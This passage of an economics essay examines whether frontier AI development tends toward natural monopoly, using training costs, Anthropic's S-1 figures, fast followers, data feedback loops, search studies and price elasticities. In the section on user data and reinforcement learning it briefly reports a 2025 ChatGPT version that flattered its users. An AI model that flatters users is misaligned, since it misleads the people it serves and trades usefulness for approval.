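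Such estimates usually count only the final training run and omit the trial runs developers make to find a design that works, which can use a lot of computing. This omission helps explain the reaction to DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released at the end of 2024 with a reported training cost of just over $5 million. GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million and, by Goldstein and Salib's account, performed far worse.

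In its technical report, DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. The company stated that this excludes its earlier research and its experiments with designs and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and, because it is based on a rental price, does not show what DeepSeek spent on buying chips. A company building V3 from nothing, without knowing in advance what would work, would have needed a much larger budget.

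Goldstein and Salib accept that DeepSeek's figure leaves out research costs but don't think this changes much. They argue that OpenAI had research costs too, and that now that DeepSeek has done the work, anyone can reproduce a model of that standard for about $5 million. The first argument is only partly convincing, because OpenAI didn't break down its figure and the two figures may not cover the same things. The second is right about V3, but a company that intends to compete next year will need a newer model, and nobody has yet published how to build one.

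### Anthropic's accounts

Until recently, outsiders had to guess how a frontier developer's fixed costs compared with its sales. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that an American company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) summarises the accounts for the first half of the year. Revenue was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier. The net loss was $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting charge for a rise in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares. The operating loss was $693 million, and the business generated $3.9 billion in cash.

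EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55 percent of its revenue. The total does not separate training from inference, but inference can be no more than the whole, so Anthropic kept at least 45 percent of its revenue after paying for the computing used to answer customers. Three equal firms would keep 33 percent in Cournot's model, and firms that sold identical products and competed only on price would keep nothing.

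Anthropic has therefore escaped the kind of price war that Korinek and Vipra thought they saw in 2024, when prices seemed barely to cover running costs. Its true margin may be below 45 percent, because other costs also rise with sales. Nearly half of its revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and any fees they charge would lower the margin. But the gap between prices and running costs is large enough to suggest that customers do not regard the leading models as interchangeable, or that chips were too scarce for rivals to undercut one another.

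The headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* points to an even larger gap. If the 85 percent is what remains after the cost of running models for customers, inference accounted for about $2.4 billion of the half-year's computing costs. That would leave about $6.5 billion for training, research and everything else, or $13 billion a year. Under Cournot's formula, three firms with fixed costs of $13 billion each need a market of at least $117 billion.

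Anthropic's revenue rose to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing. That is about $67 billion a year, which alone would be a large enough market for two such firms. If customers spend at least another $50 billion a year with OpenAI, Google and others, the formula allows for a third firm, which would match the three companies that share the lead. Even then, the match would be weak evidence for the formula, because F depends on what the 85 percent measures and is based on figures from earlier in the year.

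Goldstein and Salib noted earlier in 2026 that frontier developers were operating at a significant loss. They think heavy investment in research and growth is a more likely explanation than failed earlier investments or a market too small to cover the fixed costs.

A small example shows how their explanation could be correct. Suppose a developer trains a model for $1 billion and earns $2 billion from it the next year, after running costs. That same year it spends $3 billion on a successor, so its accounts show a loss of $1 billion. A year later the successor earns $6 billion, the next model costs $9 billion, and the loss is $3 billion. Each model earns twice its training cost, but the losses keep growing. However, a developer whose latest model will never earn back its cost would report much the same losses. Investors can tell the two cases apart only after the new model has been on sale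 for a while, or once spending stops growing.

Anthropic's results show that revenue can grow faster than costs, at least for a few months. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes items such as payment in shares, rose from minus 13 percent in the first quarter to 19 percent in the second. It then fell to 11 percent in the third, when Mowshowitz thinks the company struggled against OpenAI and others.

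Mowshowitz also calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion of it. By his count, it reached the frontier by spending only about $10 billion of investors' money on top of its revenue from customers, which is surprisingly little for an industry with supposedly prohibitive fixed costs. A company starting today would need more from investors, because it would have to match the leaders' current spending without their revenue.

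Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, about twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Such commitments can make inference a fixed cost. Inference is a variable cost when a developer rents chips as customers arrive, but it becomes a fixed cost, far larger than training, when the developer has to pay for the chips whether or not the customers come.

### Fast followers

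Goldstein and Salib mainly argue that training costs look enormous only when considered apart from revenue. They compare the cost of training GPT-5, perhaps $1 billion, with the more than $13 billion that OpenAI was expected to take in during 2025. Even if OpenAI's revenue had been the entire market, Cournot's formula would allow three firms at those figures, since √13 is about 3.6.

The argument therefore supports competition at the frontier, but not the essay's title. Goldstein and Salib's own formula for subadditivity does not include the ratio of fixed costs to revenue. A low ratio shows that duplicate training wastes little and that several firms can pay for it, much as Narechania said of ordinary software. Their F is also too small, because it covers only one training run for one model. They argue elsewhere that developers now make progress mainly by building virtual environments in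 which models train on hard problems. Those environments and the engineers who design them are also fixed costs.

Their other argument is that fast followers can offer nearly the same quality some months later for far less money, partly because methods improve. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate by the research group Epoch that the cost of training halves every eight months. If the price of laying track had fallen that fast in the nineteenth century, they say, the railways would not have been much of a natural monopoly, because a competitor could soon have built a second line cheaply.

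The other reason is the shape of the scaling laws. In the 2020 paper that Goldstein and Salib rely on, Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing used in training. Halving the error takes about a million times as much computing. This helps followers, since a model trained with a tenth of the leader's computing has an error only about 12 percent higher.

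Goldstein and Salib write that a model as good as the world's best is cheap to train six months later. But if costs halve every eight months, as they estimate, waiting six months cuts the cost by only 40 percent. In their main example, DeepSeek overtakes GPT-4 after just a year at a tenth of the cost, but the two releases were 21 months apart. Over that period, better methods and cheaper chips would have cut the cost by about 90 percent, to some $10 million. DeepSeek's $5.6 million for the final run is below that trend, but not astonishingly so.

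A follower that stays six months behind saves more than 40 percent relative to the leader's current computing budget. The leader's computing grows 4.1-fold a year, so its model of six months ago used about half as much as its current one. Better methods reduce that half by a further 40 percent, so the follower needs about 30 percent of the leader's current budget. A follower that stays a year behind needs about 9 percent.

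These percentages stay the same from one generation to the next, but the dollar amounts grow. If the leader spends $5 billion now, the follower six months behind spends about $1.5 billion. After two more years of the same trends, the leader spends $48 billion and the follower $14 billion. The railway comparison doesn't account for this growth because it depends on passengers always wanting to go to the same towns. AI customers have so far wanted more capable models every year, so a follower that matches last year's best model can serve only the customers who are still satisfied with it.

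Followers that give their models away earn nothing directly from them. Meta could afford this because it makes its money from advertising. Others need a profitable parent company, a government or investors who expect to be paid later. A follower whose funding falls short can let its lag grow from six months to a year, which in this example reduces its bill from $14 billion to about $4 billion. The lag could therefore widen without any follower leaving the market, and how far behind they actually are is an empirical question.

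Fast followers also limit what leaders can earn, because a leader can charge a high price only for what the followers cannot yet do. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* describes open-weight models as a ceiling on what the frontier laboratories can charge. If being ahead is worth $10 billion a year to a leader, after running costs, and its lead lasts six months, it can recover at most $5 billion in training costs. If the next model costs $15 billion to train, being ahead has to be worth $30 billion a year, or the lead has to last eighteen months.

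The same followers that keep prices down can therefore reduce the number of firms willing to train at the frontier. Goldstein and Salib see the short lead as an advantage. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who won a Nobel Prize in 2025, to argue that temporary profits reward innovation and that losing them quickly forces the leaders to innovate again. That works as long as each lead lasts long enough for its profits to pay for the next model. When it doesn't, some leaders may drop out or become followers.

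The argument holds up best for older capabilities. Nobody can expect a lasting monopoly on what GPT-4 could do, because a competent newcomer can now reproduce it for a few million dollars. At the frontier, each generation brings a new fixed cost F, and the number of developers depends on whether customers will pay enough extra for the latest model to cover it.

For some work, customers probably won't pay more for a better model. Someone who wants an email summarised may not notice whether the model is six months old. But small differences in quality accumulate in longer tasks. If a programming job has a hundred steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes the job 37 percent of the time, while one that is right 99.5 percent of the time finishes it 61 percent of the time. Customers with such jobs have good reason to pay for the better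 model. The more of these customers there are, the more each developer gains by spending heavily on its next model, as Sutton's cereal makers did on advertising.

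## Data feedback loops: models and experiments

When customers will pay extra for the best model, a developer gains from anything that improves its model faster than rivals can improve theirs. Its own customers may help by leaving records of what they asked for and which answers they accepted or corrected. The developer can use these records to improve the product, which attracts more customers, who leave more records. A newcomer with enough money can pay for a training run but cannot easily buy years of another firm's customer records, so this data feedback loop could protect a leader even where fixed costs do not.

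### How fast the value of data falls

In a data feedback loop, users generate data, the data improve the product, and the better product wins users from rivals. Additional data usually improve the product less as a firm grows. Early examples correct a system's most common mistakes, while later ones mostly repeat what it has already learned. Errors cannot fall below zero, and some events remain unpredictable however much data a firm has. Varian used dog photographs to show these diminishing returns in image recognition.

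A leader can extend its lead despite diminishing returns to data, because it also collects more new data than the follower. Suppose a product's quality is D^k, where D is the amount of data behind it and k is between 0 and 1, and users divide between two firms in proportion to quality raised to the power s. Returns diminish for any such k, and faster when k is small. A higher s means users are more sensitive to quality. A leader with r times as much data as the follower then attracts r^(ks) times as many users, and those users generate the next year's data. The ratio r grows if ks is greater than 1 and shrinks if ks is less than 1.

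In the table, the leader starts with 4 million recorded conversations and the follower with 1 million. Each year's product learns only from the previous year's conversations, and s is 2.

| Leader's share of conversations | Value of data falls slowly (k = 0.75) | Value of data falls quickly (k = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 80% |
| After one year | 89% | 67% |
| After two years | 96% | 59% |
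| After three years | 99% | 54% |

If old conversations stayed useful, both changes would be slower but neither would reverse.

Each extra conversation improves the follower's quality more than the leader's, even where the leader's advantage grows. With k at 0.75, an extra million conversations would raise the follower's quality by 0.68 (from 1.00 to 1.68) and the leader's by 0.52 (from 2.83 to 3.34). The leader wins because its users supply eight times as many conversations in the first year. A follower that could get data from sources besides its own users would therefore have a much better chance against the leader.

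### Markets for data

In *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of earlier theory, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) concludes that firms' ability to trade data with one another is a key factor in whether market power emerges and lasts. He distinguishes training data, which a developer uses to build its system, from input data, which the finished system receives when it makes a particular prediction. Input data might be this week's orders for a sales forecast, or the documents that a lawyer uploads to a chatbot.

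An established firm may refuse to sell training data at any reasonable price because the buyer could use the data to replace it. In slides on the same work, Gans says that sharing input data instead changes how intensely existing firms compete, but not the market's structure. Firms sometimes share input data voluntarily, though they share less if they cannot commit to sharing in advance or if they have a lot of market power.

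Gans also had the AI model Claude write a popular summary of the paper, which he posted as *Is market power in AI inevitable?*. The summary compares a start-up to a poorly funded student who overtakes richer classmates with the help of a lively study group. The study group represents the feedback loop, so the comparison works only for a start-up that already has users to learn from.

In their 2023 model of data-enabled learning, the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright distinguish learning across users from learning within one user. A navigation app learns across users when it uses one driver's delay to redirect others. A music service learns within a user when it works out what one listener likes. Across-user learning lets a large firm offer new customers a better product. Within-user learning makes existing customers reluctant to leave but gives new customers no reason to choose the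 larger firm, so several firms could survive on it, each with its own loyal customers.

Even across-user learning can divide a market if users differ enough. A firm whose model is popular with programmers collects programming data, improves its model at programming and attracts more programmers. If a rival does the same with novelists, each firm may end up dominating a niche.

### Evidence from web search

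Web search offers the best tests of the loop. Google has about 90 percent of the market, search engines record every click, and researchers can measure whether more clicks lead to better results.

For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025), Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues worked with Cliqz, a small search engine based in Munich. Cliqz took the queries that German users of its software made in one week of April 2020 and sorted them into five groups by popularity. The researchers drew 1,000 queries at random from each group. Cliqz then produced results for all 5,000 with the same algorithm but twelve different amounts of data on past clicks, from everything it had down to a thousandth. More than 560 people rated results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing which search engine had produced them.

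For popular queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20 percent of its data, and the assessors rated them about as highly as Google's and Bing's. For rare queries, quality was still rising when Cliqz used all of its data, but remained well below Google's. Rare queries made up 74 percent of the traffic, but most of them came up only about once a week, so a small search engine collects very little data on each one.

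Cliqz changed only the data, so the experiment separates the effect of data from that of the algorithm. It may exaggerate the effect for rare queries, because Cliqz scaled down the number of clicks on each link and then rounded down, which meant that a link clicked only once disappeared with even a 10 percent cut. But Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller datasets, and retraining would probably have made the search results even worse. Klein and colleagues also describe an experiment in China by Lei, Chen and Sen, in which a search engine lost access to the market leader's data. The rate at which users clicked its search suggestions fell by 4.6 percent.

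Jens Prüfer, who worked on the Cliqz study, had already developed a model with Christoph Schottmüller of how such a market tips. In that model, a firm with less user data pays more for each improvement. If it invests heavily in a better product, the dominant firm can copy the improvement at lower cost and regain its lead. Investors foresee this and do not fund the challenger, so the dominant firm can also invest less in improving its product.

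The model needs two things to be true: data must matter a great deal, and users must follow quality.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues tested both in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026). They recruited 2,354 desktop users and recorded their searches with a browser extension. They asked one group to choose a default search engine, and only 1.2 percent of the Google users picked Bing. They offered most of another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58 percent of the Google users accepted. After the two weeks, when these people had to choose again without payment, 33 percent kept Bing. It seems that many Google users had underestimated Bing, which they had hardly tried.

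A third group received $10 to switch to Bing for two days, and nobody reminded them to switch back. Of the Google users who accepted, 46 percent were still using Bing two months later. Some had come to prefer it, but 42 percent of those who stayed said they had forgotten to change back or had not bothered.

To test whether users respond to quality, the researchers secretly made Bing worse for some of the people trying it by reversing the order of the ordinary results on each page. These users rated Bing lower, but its share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out either no change or a fall of 9 points.

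Allcott and colleagues used Bing's records to estimate the value of data. For a year, they followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and measured how often people clicked the top result. Early and late searchers may click differently for other reasons, so the researchers counted only the improvement from changes in which result was on top. Returns were close to logarithmic, meaning each doubling of the data added about the same amount. Going from one search to 5,000 raised the click rate by 6.1 percentage points, or about half a point per doubling. With access to Google's data, Bing's click rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent.

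Half a point is about 2 percent of Bing's click rate. If the click rate stands for quality, k in the earlier example is about 0.03, and the leader would pull away only if s were above 30. Users who barely react when a page of results is shown in reverse order are far less sensitive than that. In the researchers' simulation, giving Bing all of Google's click data left Google's share at 88.9 percent. Removing inertia and mistaken beliefs about quality raised Bing's share from 11 to 24 percent.

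The data estimates are the most speculative part of the study, as the paper acknowledges, because they come from new search terms and rest on strong assumptions. The sample was also better educated and richer than American adults overall, and people may find it harder to switch search engines on a phone.

The two studies seem to disagree about sharing data. Klein and colleagues consider it necessary for more competition, though probably not sufficient, while Allcott and colleagues expect it to change almost nothing. Much of the difference may be due to the size of the rival search engine. Under logarithmic returns, a search engine with a thousandth of Google's data is ten doublings behind, which would lower its click rate by about five points. Bing is only a few doublings behind. A lack of data can therefore keep out a newcomer like Cliqz, which closed shortly after the experiment, without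 explaining why Google is so far ahead of Bing.

### User data and reinforcement learning

A search engine learns about a rare query mostly from people who typed that query or a similar one, but a language model can answer a question nobody has asked before by generalising from its training data. Rare requests should therefore be a smaller obstacle for a new chatbot than they were for Cliqz.

New developers can also get a lot of data without users. Abbott and Marar (2025) note in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* that developers can collect text from the web, license it from copyright holders or buy it from data brokers. Meta trained its models partly on public Facebook and Instagram posts, which others can collect too. Abbott and Marar conclude that data are an ordinary capital cost. That is reasonable for text used to train a model before launch, but the feedback loop depends on records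 that exist only because people use the product.

Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, makes this distinction from the opposite side of the debate. She argues that market power increasingly comes from controlling how future data are generated and who can see them, and less from owning a large stock of old data. Her case study is Google's search monopoly, which a US court ruled illegal in 2024. An OECD policy brief from June 2026 takes a middle position. It describes the market for foundation models as dynamic over the past three years but warns that established firms could become entrenched in concentrated segments such as hardware and data.

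Goldstein and Salib think that the loop has largely stopped mattering for AI because developers now improve their models through reinforcement learning. A model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer is easy to check, such as a mathematics question, and training makes the reasoning that produced correct answers a little more likely to recur. Engineers supply the problems, the virtual environments and the rewards, so Goldstein and Salib consider user data "to a first approximation, irrelevant".

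Goldstein and Salib add that too much user data can do harm. In April 2025, OpenAI had to deal with a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, which they take as a sign that training on users' preferences can quickly make a model less useful. The episode is good evidence that approval is a poor measure of quality. It is less informative about other usage data, such as whether a program a customer requested still works a week later.

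Goldstein and Salib concede that user data could become important again as reinforcement learning spreads to jobs that are hard to simulate. They imagine a model learning an electrician's work by watching through a camera and telling a person what to do, and ask whether that person would be a customer or a paid teacher. If developers pay teachers, any rival with enough money can hire some too, and the lessons become another fixed cost. But if customers provide the lessons free while they work, the developer with the most customers gets the most lessons.

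Coding assistants already come close to the second case. The assistant proposes a change, and the programmer accepts, edits or rejects it. The programmer's project serves as an environment that no engineer had to build, and the decision serves as a rough reward, since people sometimes accept code that turns out to be wrong. AI developers can also build coding exercises with automatic tests, so the value of data from real projects depends on how much it adds to those exercises.

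### When the customer does the learning

Often one company trains a model and another sees how people use it. Cursor, for example, sells a coding tool that combines models from several developers with its own instructions and software. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) calls such a business a deployer. As customers use the product, the deployer learns the model's strengths, its typical failures and the best ways to adapt it. The paper gives records of accepted and rejected code as an example but does not measure how much they help.

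The model has two periods. In the first, an established developer sets its fee and its openness, meaning how much information and how many tools it publishes for adapting its AI model. In the second, a rival developer arrives and the deployer can switch. Openness encourages the deployer to use the first developer's AI model and gain experience with it, but some of the published material also makes the rival's easier to adapt.

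The best strategy for the established developer depends on how much the deployer learns. If the deployer learns little, keeping it would cost too much, so the developer publishes everything and charges a high fee until the deployer leaves. With more learning, the developer keeps the fee high but publishes less, to make switching harder. When learning is very strong, the developer cuts the fee so that the deployer builds enough experience to stay, and can then publish more again.

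This result depends on whether the deployer can take its experience to a rival. Suppose that adapting either model from scratch costs $10 million, and that experience with the established model saves $4 million on adapting its next version. The rival must then offer an extra $4 million in value to win the deployer. If three quarters of the experience carries over, adapting the rival's model costs $7 million, and the rival needs to offer only an extra $1 million in value. Xu and colleagues likewise find that portable experience makes the deployer harder to keep.

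The effect of a government rule requiring full openness also depends on whether experience is portable. When experience is tied to one model, the rule can make switching so attractive that the developer stops trying to keep the deployer and raises its fee. The deployer may then adapt the model less than before, despite having more information, and society can be worse off. This problem can disappear when experience is portable. A subsidy for using models can fail in a similar way, because the developer may raise its fee by more than the subsidy. A merger between developer and deployer removes the fee but commits the deployer to one model, so it helps when learning is strong and can do harm when learning is weak.

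Developers have moved both toward and away from releasing model weights. Meta let anyone download its Llama models through 2025 but did not release the weights of Muse Spark in 2026. OpenAI kept its best models closed but released open-weight ones in August 2025. The theory is compatible with either choice, so neither is strong evidence for it.

In this model, learning makes the deployer cheaper to keep as a customer but does not improve the underlying AI model, whose quality Xu and colleagues hold fixed. A developer could keep its business customers this way without gaining any lead in research. By contrast, a developer that sells its own coding agent or chatbot receives the records directly and can use them to train its next model.

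Assistants that remember their users work more like the music service. Stored details about someone's job, family and writing style are input data in Gans's sense, and they improve the answers for that person only. They can still matter. Schaefer and Sapi's observational study of Yahoo's search engine, as summarised by Klein and colleagues, found that personal information sped up learning from additional data. But memory gives a new customer no reason to prefer the largest assistant, so it is more likely to preserve the existing division of the market than to produce one winner. It may also be fairly portable, since a user can ask one assistant to list what it remembers and give the list to another, although the list would omit anything the first assistant had learned but could not put into words.

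## Prices, market shares and switching: evidence from transactions

If an assistant's memory makes users reluctant to switch, few should leave when a rival releases a better model. Purchase records can test this and help show how much a seller with a large market share could charge. The best records cover American consumers who pay by card and software developers who pay by the token, two groups that respond to prices very differently.

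### Consumers who pay

Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, used card records covering 174 million Americans and 114 billion transactions from January 2021 to April 2026 to identify payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some people may pay for AI subscriptions with cards missing from the data, so the main analysis keeps only the months in which a person made at least 20 transactions. That leaves 82 million people, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*.

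In April 2026, 2.9 percent of these consumers paid for at least one of the four services. OpenAI had 2.4 percent of the consumers as paying customers and Anthropic had 0.5 percent, so about 83 percent of those who paid for any of the services paid OpenAI. Nearly all paying consumers had plans costing $30 a month or less. People under 55 were 1.8 times as likely to pay as older people.

Many AI subscribers stopped paying within a year. According to the study figures Faisal (2026) reports in *Harvard Study*, 77 percent of people paying OpenAI for the first time were still paying after one month, 65 percent after three months, 55 percent after six and about 45 percent after a year. Anthropic kept about 30 percent for a year, and Google kept the fewest of the four. Netflix and Spotify kept roughly 70 percent in the same data.

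The yearly figure understates the loyalty of OpenAI's established customers. In the first month 23 percent of new subscribers left, but between the sixth and twelfth months only about 3 percent of those remaining left each month. At that rate, two thirds of them would stay for another year. Many newcomers were presumably just trying the product, and a fast-growing service always has many newcomers.

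People who cancel may also return to the free version instead of moving to a rival, so the timing of switches is better evidence of competition. According to a Chinese summary of the study, 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费* (2026), when OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the rate of switching to it or renewing rose by about 25 percent that month. Anthropic's share of buyers tripled between January and April 2026, after it released Claude 4.6.

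### A large share with little power over price

Egan and colleagues then estimated a model of demand to find out how subscribers would respond to a price rise. It builds on a method that the economist Matthew Gentzkow published in 2007. Each person places a value on each service, and the value of having both is

value(A and B) = value(A) + value(B) + Γ.

If Γ is negative, the services are substitutes, because having one makes the other less useful. If Γ is positive, they are complements.

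Someone who pays for both ChatGPT and Claude may find that the two work well together, or may simply like AI. Records that follow the same person for years help separate these explanations. An enthusiast is likely to pay for ChatGPT with or without Claude, but if the two are complements, people will be more likely to pay for ChatGPT in the months when they also pay for Claude.

The researchers found that people differ a great deal in how much they value AI in general and much less in which provider they prefer. The correlation between people's tastes for OpenAI's and Anthropic's services was 0.89. Paying for several services at once was common but had declined as the services became more alike.

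Suppose a subscriber values ChatGPT at $30 a month, Claude at $28 and the pair at $38, so Γ is −$20. Each service costs $20. She buys only ChatGPT, which leaves her $10 better off, compared with $8 better off for Claude alone and $2 worse off for both. If OpenAI raises its price to $23, ChatGPT would leave her only $7 better off, so she would switch to Claude. If every subscriber were like her, OpenAI could have all of them as customers and still lose them to Claude by charging $23.

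Economists summarise such responses as a price elasticity, the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1 percent. 凤凰网 reports an estimate of about −4.6, so a 10 percent price rise would cost a provider roughly 46 percent of its subscribers. For a firm that sets its price p to maximise current profit, with a cost of c per customer, the standard formula is

(p − c)/p = 1/|elasticity|.

With an elasticity of −4.6, the firm keeps about 22 percent of the price, or $4.35 of a $20 subscription, after paying the cost of serving the customer.

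This elasticity reflects more than competition between providers, because some of the people who would stop paying OpenAI after a price rise would use ChatGPT's free version instead. A monopolist with a free version would lose paying customers in the same way. The estimate also probably depends heavily on the model's assumptions, because the main consumer plans have stayed near $20 a month for years and few subscribers have ever faced a price rise. The similarity of people's tastes across providers and the jumps in switching are more direct evidence of competition.

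The card data leave out free users and business accounts and may miss subscriptions bought through Apple's or Google's app stores. They end before the current generation of models. Nordqvist also notes that one of the researchers, Vincent Yao, is a paid consultant to Fiserv, the payments company that supplied the records, though Yao states that Fiserv did not direct the study.

Consumers provided about 60 percent of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026 but about 20 percent of Anthropic's. The low margin on consumers is therefore compatible with Anthropic's accounts, in which at least 45 percent of revenue remained after computing costs. Businesses may be less sensitive to price than consumers.

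### Companies that pay by the token

Companies that build AI into their own software usually buy tokens through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied this trade on two platforms. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through a single connection. Microsoft's Azure hosts a narrower selection, mainly OpenAI's models, for customers that are probably larger and more established than OpenRouter's. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft and a third at Amazon.

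No developer held the largest share of tokens on OpenRouter for long in 2025. Anthropic's share peaked at 50 percent early in the year, Google's passed 40 percent around midyear, and xAI took the lead after releasing a cheap coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, in August. The ten most popular models in December handled about 60 percent of all tokens, and none had existed in February.

Individual uses were more concentrated than the platform as a whole, because different developers led in different uses. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage shares. It is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal firms. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000. Translation scored nearly 8,000, about what two firms with shares of 89 and 11 percent would produce.

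Open-weight models cost almost 90 percent less than closed models with the same test scores, but most customers still chose closed ones. The paper's introduction puts the open-weight share of tokens consistently below 30 percent, but in its weekly data the share rose from about 25 percent in January to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent. Either way, many buyers paid eight to ten times as much for a model that tested no better, perhaps because they wanted reliability, privacy or support, or because the tests missed real differences in ability.

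On Azure, the share of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 percent in mid-2025. Most of these companies still sent over 90 percent of their tokens to one model, which Demirer and colleagues take as a sign of experimentation. But a company that uses two OpenAI models counts as using more than one, while a company that buys GPT-4o on Azure and Claude elsewhere counts as using only one. The data are therefore a better measure of loyalty to a model than of loyalty to a developer.

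New releases also suggest that some business customers prefer a particular developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and use of other developers' models hardly fell. Price cuts, by contrast, seem to draw use away from other developers. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI discounted two of its models, Terra and Luna, for nearly three weeks. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that Terra's daily tokens rose 5.6-fold and Luna's 13.8-fold, with most of the gain coming from other developers' models. Nearly a third of the people who tried a discounted model kept using it.

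Estimates of how businesses respond to price are much lower than the one for consumers.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Price elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and colleagues | Consumer subscriptions | About −4.6 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Companies hosting the same open-weight model | −1.11 |
| Lisk | Groups of models on OpenRouter | About −0.78 |

The last figure comes from Lisk's *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (2026), a student paper that used six months of weekly data. *State of AI* (2026), which covers 100 trillion tokens from the same marketplace, also found that demand responded little to price and that many customers would pay extra for quality or stability.

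These elasticities cannot be good guides to lasting market power. Under the formula above, an elasticity of −1.11 would let a host charge about ten times its costs, but more than twenty companies host some of these models, and all of them run the same weights. With an elasticity of −0.78, a seller could increase its revenue by raising its price, and should already have done so. The low figures more likely reflect slow reactions. Few companies change their software in response to one day's price change, though they may do so after six months. OpenRouter's software also chooses hosts for many requests, partly on price, so some of the measured response comes from that software rather than from customers.

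### Cheaper old abilities and dearer new ones

Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model about as capable as the original GPT-4 fell roughly a thousandfold in two years, equivalent to halving every ten weeks. The comparison relies on test scores, so it may exaggerate the fall if cheap models do better on tests than in use.

During 2025 the average price paid on OpenRouter stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens, because users moved to better models as prices fell. Programmers used fairly advanced models, while people who wanted translations mostly used weaker and much cheaper ones.

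Goldstein and Salib cite an eightfold drop in price from OpenAI's o3 model to GPT-5 as evidence against natural monopoly. OpenAI's list prices per million tokens only partly support that figure.

| Model and date | Input | Output | Cost of 3 million input and 1 million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 at launch, April 2025 | $10 | $40 | $70 |
| o3 after a price cut, June 2025 | $2 | $8 | $14 |
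| GPT-5 at launch, August 2025 | $1.25 | $10 | $13.75 |

Between the launch of GPT-5's predecessor and the launch of GPT-5, the input price fell eightfold and the output price fourfold. Nearly all of the saving came in June, when OpenAI cut the price of the older model. This is good evidence that prices can fall quickly, but not that GPT-5 was much cheaper than the model it replaced.

In 2026, prices for the most capable models went up. Tunguz, a venture investor, reports that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in July at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5, and that the price of Google's flagship rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. In November, CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, promoted a study that described generative AI prices as plunging, which is true for a fixed level of ability but not for these flagships. Flagship prices may have risen because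 the leading developers gained market power, or only because larger models cost more to run.

### Blind comparisons and app downloads

Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, separated customers' preferences for a model's answers from their preferences for its brand or convenience by using votes from LMArena, the public leaderboard that Korinek and Vipra relied on. Voters there choose between two answers before learning which models wrote them.

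Caoui estimated how much users valued features of an answer and let those values depend on the request. Users generally preferred models with higher test scores, but their tastes differed, mainly over style, such as length, tone and formatting. High scores on coding tests made a model's answers more attractive for programming and mathematics and less attractive for writing and casual conversation.

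Caoui compared the models available in July 2024 with those available a year later. The benefit to the average user rose by 38 percent if people picked the best model for each request, and by 54 percent if they stayed with one company. Greater model intelligence accounted for 61 percent of the average user's gain, and for 71 percent of the gain in coding.

Caoui converted the gain to dollars by assuming that chatbots were worth $98 a month to the average user in July 2024, which puts the gain at $37 to $53 a month. But Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, report $98 as the average for July 2025, based on how much Americans would have to be paid to give up chatbots for a month. If $98 is the July 2025 value, the gain is $27 to $34 a month.

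By March 2026 the average had risen to $124.50, but the median was $11.40, so a minority of people value chatbots very highly. The low median helps explain why so few people pay $20 a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked about losing all chatbots at once, but losing only one would matter much less to anyone who considers the others close substitutes.

Blind votes don't measure what people would pay, or whether they would leave an assistant that already has information about them. Some users become attached to a particular model. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI brought back the older GPT-4o because many users preferred its style.

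A study described by the University of Maryland's Smith School looked at app-store data for seven AI assistants worldwide from May 2023 to December 2025. Major launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, and the researchers found little sign that the leading assistants took users from one another. They concluded that the market was not winner-take-all.

This can be consistent with the switching in the card data, because downloading a second app is free and does not require deleting the first, whereas a second subscription costs another $20 a month. Rapid growth can also hide competition, since even when two assistants both gain users, one may have gained fewer than it would have without the other's launch.

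### Four ways to measure a share

A competition authority that investigates a merger usually starts by defining the market and calculating each firm's share. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, examined revenue, tokens, downloads and web traffic as possible measures of market share for AI models. He found that data covering the whole market in comparable units are hard to get.

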